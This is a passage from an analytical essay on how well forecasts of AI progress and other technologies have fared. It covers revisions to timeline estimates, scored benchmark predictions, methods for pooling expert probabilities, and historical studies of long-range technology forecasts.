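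Augenblick and Rabin's measure requires a fixed date, and the start of 2026 is convenient because several published figures fall close to it. That date was the median in early 2023 and the lower quartile in both February and July 2025. The 2022 figure isn't public in the same form, so the table uses an assumed 10%.

| Date of forecast | Chance of arrival by the start of 2026 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
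| Early 2022 | 10% (assumed) | |
| Early 2023 | 50% | 0.16 |
| February 2025 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| July 2025 | 25% | 0 |
| After the date passed | 0% | 0.0625 |

Total movement is 0.285, about three times the starting uncertainty of 0.09. Most of it comes from the jump between 2022 and 2023, which had at most a one in five chance if the 10% was rational. This history is consistent with overreaction to a burst of impressive models, but also with a reasonable response to strong evidence about a milestone that then happened to miss its deadline, as it had an even chance of doing. For a forecast that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's limit for a single history is 1.64, nearly six times the community's total.

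The early revisions are also hard to interpret because the number of respondents grew. About 20 people had answered in early 2020, according to The Decoder, compared with 747 three years later and some 1,800 by July 2026. When newcomers with shorter timelines join, the median moves earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

The question's title has also changed. It has at times been *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which suggests something much more demanding than "weakly general AI". The titles also differ in whether the system must be publicly known or publicly announced. If the detailed conditions stayed the same, a careful forecaster would have no reason to revise, but people who read only the title would move their dates earlier when the word "weakly" appeared. The conditions may also now be making the date later, because a company with a very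 capable model has little reason to demonstrate that it can explore every room of an old video game.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked large groups of AI researchers when machines, without help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. The 2022 survey moved the date one year earlier, to 2060, and the 2023 survey moved it another 13 years earlier, to 2047.

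This looks like a group that ignored gradual progress until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and then corrected all at once, but it could also reflect a change in who was surveyed. Each survey drew a new sample of researchers who had published at leading conferences, and the field grew and changed a great deal after 2016. Two revisions also make only one successive pair, which is too little data for Nordhaus's test to distinguish sluggishness from chance.

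Researchers also changed their answers about particular tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already and definitely could by 2024, so they had corrected only part of their error. Most of the other task dates also moved significantly earlier. But some forecasts in the 2016 survey were too early. Its median date for AI to provide telephone banking as well as a person was 2022, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists this as not yet achieved.

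Wording affects the answers in these surveys more than any of the revisions did. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to be no harder than doing every task. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent about the near future. The combined answers about tasks gave a 10% chance that machines would surpass people at everything by 2027, while the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. A survey that replaced one question with the other could report a revision of decades even if no researcher had changed their mind.

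### Shared errors

Dozens of task dates moved earlier in the same year, but the same few models probably prompted most of the changes, so each extra history adds little evidence that researchers had been too slow. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating AC, where each extra method adds little. If the errors of 20 histories have an average correlation of 0.5, together they carry about as much information as two unrelated histories. Kokotajlo's forecasts for AC, SAR and AGI also overlap, because one METR report can move all three.

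Even when the histories are unrelated, a test needs many of them. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight, then checked how often statistical tests detected the error. With 100 complete histories, their own test detected it 63% of the time, and a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time. With ten histories, the rates fell to 13% and 8%, not much higher than the 5% rate at which such tests wrongly flag rational forecasters.

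## How recent forecasts of AI progress scored, and how much to defer to others

A forecaster can revise consistently and still start from a badly wrong estimate. Once a question resolves, anyone can compare the estimate with the result. Dozens of short-term questions about AI have now resolved, and most forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

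In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. He compared the first predictions with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 68%. They had thought both results extremely unlikely. They also somewhat underestimated progress at understanding videos. But AI improved more slowly than they expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

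Google published the MATH result on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the same forecast would have been too high. Hypermind's software had also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The result was still surprising, because Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

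A year later, the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. The median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. His own forecasts did better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add, though he forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

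In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

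| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on better language models, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence in the experts' favour, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

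### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
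|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% task time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

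The FrontierMath and revenue results come from Todd's October 2026 scorecard. 23% of the experts had expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI did so more than three years early. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 was closer than most about the level but still years too late.

The programming result is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts, surveyed in November and December 2025, gave a median forecast of 33% for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A comment on the report points out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about one time in twenty, and companies test many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. Todd gives 53%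 for the end of 2025, which would be only three more problems on a set that size.

The task time horizon is a better test of how the panel thinks about growth. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to the trend since 2019, but the horizon had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of December, and Todd forecast six.

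The same experts gave 2030 as their median for AI reaching a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At the experts' own implied doubling time of seven months, AI would get there in autumn 2027. Perhaps they expected growth to slow, or to outrun METR's ability to measure it, but some probably answered the two questions without comparing them.

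Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem was about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved one. The institute's *Wave 2* report (2025) covers answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

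In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Todd thinks it is probably right but says formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution fails, he reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so the 2054 date was much too late for problems of at least some importance.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, because the record score on a benchmark can only rise. If a forecast for 2030 is too low, the record can pass it in 2026, but nobody can show that a forecast is too high until 2030 is over. Several of the questions Todd scores were still open in October 2026. Steinhardt scored his questions on their due dates, and the institute did the same for the tournament's benchmark questions, so those results avoid this bias. They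 still show that forecasters underestimated progress.

### Forecasts for a single year

A group that followed AI closely predicted benchmark scores much more accurately. Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced soon after the survey opened.

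| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated the Cybench score partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which could be seen as a sign that their models were dangerous.

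The one large error was in revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was too low, as it was for Cotra, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

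Cotra came third in this survey. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts were somewhat too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. People often accuse AI forecasters of the opposite mistake, expecting too much commercial use and too little technical progress. Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion in revenue for the three companies, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that median by July.

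She also listed five things that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of 2026, and gave each prediction about an 80% chance of being right. One was writing a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she says she decided that this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Either way, someone who makes five predictions at 80% should expect one to fail.

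Some apparent forecasting errors come from the measurements. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had shown its panel a starting value of 2%, but the researchers who produced that value later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, AI was already assisting with 4.1% of work in November 2024, and panellists given that starting value might have made a good forecast.

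### Where progress was slower than forecast

Forecasters overestimate progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of the amount superforecasters predicted and a sixtieth of the amount experts predicted.

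Some AI forecasts have also been too high, mostly about things other than test scores. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by less.

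Leaders of AI companies have often given dates that were too early. Todd's rule is that what they expect in six months takes six to eighteen months. It isn't clear how to extend this rule to longer forecasts. A milestone they expect in two years could take two to three years if they tend to be up to a year early, or as long as six if their estimates can be three times too short. Murphy and colleagues put the leaders' dates for human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of these forecasts can't be scored yet.

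It can also be hard to tell whether a leader has missed a date. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI that seemed like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he said AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027. The second milestone is much more demanding, so the later date doesn't by itself show that his first forecast slipped. He also has a commercial reason to sound confident, since investors pay for expected growth.

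Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Their success gives little reason to prefer a late date for advanced AI, because Todd also expected small effects despite having argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030. If someone with a short timeline had given small effects a 95% chance and someone with a long timeline had given them 99%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the long timeline would be only 1.04.

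### From a benchmark to an arrival date

If AI beats a benchmark forecast by four years, the forecaster should not automatically bring the milestone forward by four years. The right change depends on how closely the forecaster thinks the two dates are related. Let σ_B be the standard deviation of the forecast date for the benchmark, σ_M the standard deviation for the milestone, and ρ the correlation between the two dates. If the benchmark arrives x years early and the relationship is roughly linear, the expected date of the milestone moves earlier by

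ρ × (σ_M / σ_B) × x.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of when a benchmark will be passed has a standard deviation of two years, and their estimate of when a milestone will be reached has a standard deviation of ten. If the benchmark is passed four years earlier than expected and the correlation between the two dates is 0.1, the forecaster should move the milestone two years earlier. If the correlation is 0.5, they should move it ten years earlier. A large surprise can therefore justify an even larger revision, but only for a forecaster who already thought the benchmark tracked progress toward the milestone.

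Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. The two disagree more about what high benchmark scores imply than about how fast scores will rise. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

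METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a way to locate such disagreements. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical test results and asked what would follow if AI achieved them. Someone who makes such a conditional forecast decides beforehand how much the result should count, and so can't later dismiss it or treat it as decisive.

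AI began solving open mathematics problems soon after it mastered FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems with known answers. The gap between solving such problems and having new ideas was therefore small, though Todd had thought it might be large. This is a reason to expect mathematics benchmarks to predict AI's performance in mathematical research. It is weaker evidence about AI research, given the differences between benchmarks and real projects.

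### Whose record is relevant

Nobody has a scored record of predicting AGI, so people who want to defer to good forecasters have to rely on records from easier questions, which apply only in part. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved tournament questions, even though the experts had done better on AI benchmarks. The institute also found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. The most and least accurate quarters of participants had similar views about the rest of the century.

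Simple formulas have a better forecasting record than most people. The tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favors such rules. Still, before deferring to a panel on a measurable quantity, it is worth checking whether the panel's forecast is better than one made by extending the trend.

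Knowing which group a forecaster belongs to isn't enough to decide how much to defer to them either, because groups change. In 2022, superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than experts did. By spring 2026, their forecast dates were earlier than the experts' by two years for the eight-hour time horizon and three years for AGI. Someone who had learned in 2022 to shift superforecasters' AI dates earlier would by then have been correcting for a difference that had reversed.

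*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters, which avoids the changes in membership that complicate the Metaculus series. LEAP can also do this, because it asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were small, in a year when AI progress exceeded several of the panel's forecasts.

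### Shared evidence and outspoken forecasters

Several people who agree may all be relying on the same evidence. Suppose a reader gives a milestone a 20% chance by 2030. Two friends who also started at 20% moved to 50% after reading a METR report, so each gave the report a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who counts the friends separately multiplies the odds by 4 twice and arrives at 80%. But both friends relied on the same report, so if they judged it correctly, the reader should multiply by 4 only once and arrive at 50%. If the reader had already updated on the report, the friends' agreement would be a reason to check the ratio of 4, but not to apply it again.

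Forecasts often overlap in this way because forecasters draw on each other's work. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's blog on how badly forecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and took it as a warning. Averaging the tournament's forecasts with Steinhardt's would therefore count some of his evidence twice. Similarly, Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's opinion, so a simple average of their estimates gives Lifland's opinion more than half the weight.

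Herding also makes a group look more certain than it is. Suppose twenty forecasters' dates have a standard deviation of ten years, and everyone then sees the median and moves halfway towards it. The standard deviation falls to five years, although the group has no new evidence about the technology. Moving towards the median may be sensible for each person, but the narrower range is then a misleading measure of how much the group knows. Survey organisers can avoid this by collecting estimates before people see one another's.

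Public forecasts are also a biased sample of what people believe. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 20 expect AGI within five years. If half of those 20 publish their views but only one in twenty of the others do, a reader will find ten short timelines and four long ones. The AI Digest survey shows how strong this selection can be. Half of its respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's experts, who were recruited from several professions, gave a median of 2050 for a less demanding milestone.

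Steinhardt had found experts too pessimistic in casual conversation, but those who entered the tournament did fairly well. He suggests that people who register forecasts are more likely to be right, and that having to give numbers also makes them think harder.

A single famous correct forecast is weaker evidence. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, a forecast the critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but many prominent people make bold predictions, and some will come true by chance. One would want to see his other forecasts before giving his next one extra weight.

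Forecasting software can easily supply more forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that these programs now predict better than the general public but worse than the best human forecasters. But programs built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may be little more useful than one.

### Pooling probabilities

Combining forecasts usually improves them. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend.

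The method used to combine forecasts matters most when forecasters disagree strongly. If one says 1% and another says 50%, the average probability is 25.5%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 9%. The ordinary average makes sense if one of them has the right model and nobody knows which. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates from similar evidence, because it gives more weight to the first forecaster's claim that the event is very unlikely.

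Both methods are too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50% and each finds an independent reason to move to 70%. Each reason multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify 93%. If all three found the same reason, the answer is still 70%. Most AI forecasters read the same few reports, so the right answer will usually be closer to the ordinary average than to the higher figure you get by treating their reasons as independent.

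For timelines, averaging experts' probabilities for fixed dates is better than averaging their median dates, because it keeps their disagreement in the result. Murphy and colleagues calculate that 49% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. The combined distribution therefore has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. A reader who adopts the median expert's range will be more confident than the group's combined forecast justifies.

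### Moving partway to a panel's view

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2039 and wants to account for LEAP's spring 2026 forecast. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those figures apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. The unconditional chances are therefore roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's unconditional median is about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 date people usually quote.

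The reader also has to check what the question asked. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than its arrival. An earlier LEAP question, which asked panellists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, caused confusion for a similar reason. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities that the progress would occur, although a panellist may well expect colleagues to call progress rapid without agreeing with them. It corrected the report after the criticism recorded in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

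Suppose the reader's 60% uses the same definition. The panel's forecasts of scores and time horizons have been too slow, so the reader moves the panel's AGI dates five years earlier. The size of this correction is a judgement, but it should be smaller than one based on the benchmark misses alone, because the panellists had already seen some of those results when they answered. The correction raises the panel's chance of AGI by 2039 from 20% to about 29%.

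The reader's odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and the corrected panel's are about 0.41. With equal weights, the pooled odds are

√(1.5 × 0.41) ≈ 0.78,

which is a probability of 44%. Without the correction it would be 38%. A reader with a good scored record on AI questions might give the panel only a quarter of the weight and end at 52%. Someone with no record and no special knowledge has little reason to give the panel less than half.

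The reader should keep a record of the original 60% alongside the pooled 44%. If the panel raises its forecast next year because of a METR result the reader has already used, the reader can then update their own forecast and the panel's separately and pool them again. Raising the 44% once for the result and again for the panel's reaction to it would count the result twice.

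## How accurate technology forecasts are over decades

The AI forecasts scored so far looked only a few years ahead. EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* defines long-range forecasts as those that look at least ten years ahead. To find some whose dates have passed, researchers have gone back to predictions made in the last century about other technologies. The success rates they found vary from 14% to 76%, largely because they defined success differently.

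In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*) asked eight reviewers to score the list. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*) compared about 300 forecasts with when the events happened. Mullins, one of those colleagues, then studied long-range forecasts about the economy, population and energy as well as technology (2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). Kott and Perconti (2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*) scored predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

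| Study | Long-range forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Reviewers judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those looking 11 years or more ahead | Event happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, from documents of 1964 to 2000 | Event happened within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

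### What counts as correct

Kott and Perconti used the most generous rule. A technology counted if any developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or used it even experimentally by 2020. A technology that arrived in 1999 scored as well as one that arrived in 2019, so the 76% is little evidence that the forecasters got the timing right. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts after Kott and Perconti had removed the forecasters' hedges, changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available". Kott and Perconti didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted.

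The forecasts also came from five sources, one of them a novel, and some contradicted each other. One author expected no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. Another pair of forecasts, about electromagnetic guns, conflicted in a similar way. At most two of these four forecasts could be right, which may partly explain why weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest score of any category, at 50%.

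Studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues both allowed timing errors of up to 30% of the forecast horizon. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, and a thirty-year forecast had nine years of leeway on each side. Mullins found nearly the same success rate at every horizon, with 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Because the leeway grows with the horizon, a steady success rate means that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. Fye and colleagues found a steep decline, from 38% or 39% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. Mullins had far more long-range forecasts, but they covered many subjects besides technology.

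Mullins's overall rate gives a rough idea of how wide a forecast range should be. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast date, a 35% chance of landing within 30% of the horizon implies a standard deviation of about two thirds of the horizon. For a milestone forecast to be ten years away, an 80% range would then run from about 1.5 to 18.5 years. Real delays can be much longer, so the upper end should probably be later.

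Kokotajlo's August 2026 range for an Automated Coder (AC) passes this test. His median was fifteen months away, and his range ran from a third of that horizon to nearly three times it. In proportion to the horizon, the range was wider than it needed to be, given Mullins's record, even though the near date made the forecast sound precise.

The 30% rule favours forecasts of fast-growing quantities such as computing power, because the same error in the forecast level produces a smaller error in the date. If a forecast is 10% too high, a quantity growing by 1% a year reaches the forecast level almost ten years late, while one growing by 30% a year reaches it about four months late. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, within the roughly eight years the rule allows on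 each side.

### Computers and everything else

Forecasts about computing have also done better under the other rules. Albright's reviewers judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication correct, and half or fewer in every other field. The misses included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities at night. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for sensing, communication and other information technologies, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, but they could not explain why from their data.

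Albright suggests that by 1967 anyone could see computing getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, and that trend continued. But someone who had extended the previous decades' progress in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more by 2000 than people got. Extrapolation works when a trend lasts, as it did for computing, but a forecaster in 1967 still had to work out which trend would last.

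Most of the successful forecasts about information technology were about what machines would do with more speed, memory or bandwidth. AI is an information technology too, but a forecast of human-level AI also needs a judgement about how much computing power or benchmark performance is enough. In 1964 forecasters at RAND, an American research institute, expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which nobody could check by measuring how fast computers had become.

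Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a further difficulty for timelines that depend on AI's effects on society. Experts did no better in their own field than anyone else.

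### Predictions of human-level AI

For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

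AI Impacts later found a spreadsheet error in the data. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had thought identified experts recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. A researcher who built a detailed model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their comparison doesn't show whether AI researchers know more than other people.

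The predictions in the dataset cluster at 15 to 25 years away. This may be partly because the dataset holds only predictions that someone chose to make public, and people who expect AI in 200 years have less reason to announce it. The cluster alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss every forecast that puts AI a couple of decades away, as some people do on the grounds that people have always said so.

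### The dispute over futurists

Part of the disagreement about long-range forecasting comes from scoring individual futurists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions for 2009 had been entirely correct. Armstrong recruited volunteers to check the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged fewer than half true or mostly true. They also checked the book's predictions for 2019 and judged more than half plainly false.

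In 2022 the forecasting consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It judged somewhat under half of the checkable ones correct, with Heinlein doing worst. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, drew on this work in his essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He saw no reason to think that serious long-range forecasting was hopeless, since many of the predictions were far from obvious and the writers had made them without much care.

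Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, was much less impressed. He scored a different group and gave Kurzweil 7%, though on different predictions from the ones Armstrong used. He found most of Alvin Toffler's writing too vague to score, and said that Toffler often declared a trend important just as it was about to stop. The programmer Steve Yegge, who knew his industry well, got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions and making very cautious ones of his own.

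Caplan's perfect score shows why a success rate alone can't measure a forecaster's skill. Anyone can be right every time by predicting only what is nearly certain, and someone who is right about half the unlikely events they predict may be an excellent forecaster. To judge forecasters, readers need to know how likely each event seemed at the time, which futurists rarely say. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most by calling all 100 of their innovations "very likely". If they meant a probability of 80% or more, they were considerably overconfident, since less than half of their predictions were right.

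*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that nobody should draw major conclusions from Mullins's study, which Muehlhauser had commissioned for Open Philanthropy. His argument applies to the whole record of historical forecasts, because forecasters seldom gave probabilities and many of their statements can't be judged at all. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that a data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could mean thousands of users or billions. Mullins could establish the outcome of only 57% of the forecasts that were precise enough to check.

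Even a precise forecast needs a baseline to be judged against. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise in which experts predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so the result is modest evidence of skill. The evidence would be weaker if a simple rule such as "nothing much will change" had also got 12 or 13 right, but the study didn't include such a comparison.

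Muehlhauser is right that a forecaster can't use these studies to judge how much to trust a date thirty years away. Karnofsky's conclusion still holds because it is narrower. The record is too poor to show either that long-range forecasting works or that it can't work. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objected to the question itself, arguing that long-range forecasting is trivially possible for some things and trivially impossible for others.

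Philip Tetlock, who ran the Good Judgment Project, has better data. In the 1980s and 1990s he asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded political questions, some of them covering 25 years. In 2023 he and his colleagues published long-range results for rare, slow-developing events. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

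### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Several of these studies suggest that forecasters should trust trends over opinions. In Mullins's sample, extrapolating numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for asking experts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an earlier analysis she did for the US Defense Department, which also found quantitative trends better for predicting timing.

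But the gap between 48% and 16% overstates the difference between the methods. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, which also contained some of the vaguest statements. For example, it predicted a light, rocket-type infantry weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka, in use since 1942. The trend forecasts came from just three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Without the best of them, a NASA report on space, the rate for trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models. Mullins's results may reflect the quality of a few reports as much as the quality of the methods.

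Meng and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison by testing experts and simple models on the same quantities, the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They set the experts' earlier estimates against forecasts the models made from the data available at the time. The models assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, or with each doubling of total production. The models had median forecasts closer to the actual costs than the experts did, and 90% ranges that contained those costs more often.

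However, both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology, though the models were more accurate. Meng and colleagues think that government policy and market changes altered the trend, which no one could have predicted by fitting a formula to older data. Extrapolation also underestimated progress on many AI benchmarks.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. That suits AI timelines quite well, because a forecaster can extrapolate the task time horizon with a formula but has to ask people what time horizon an AC would need. Adjusting the formula's result by intuition is riskier. Mullins cites an older study in which experts revised quantitative forecasts and made them less accurate, and another in which groups' joint judgements were less accurate than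 the average of separate judgements.

### Scoring a forecast given as percentiles

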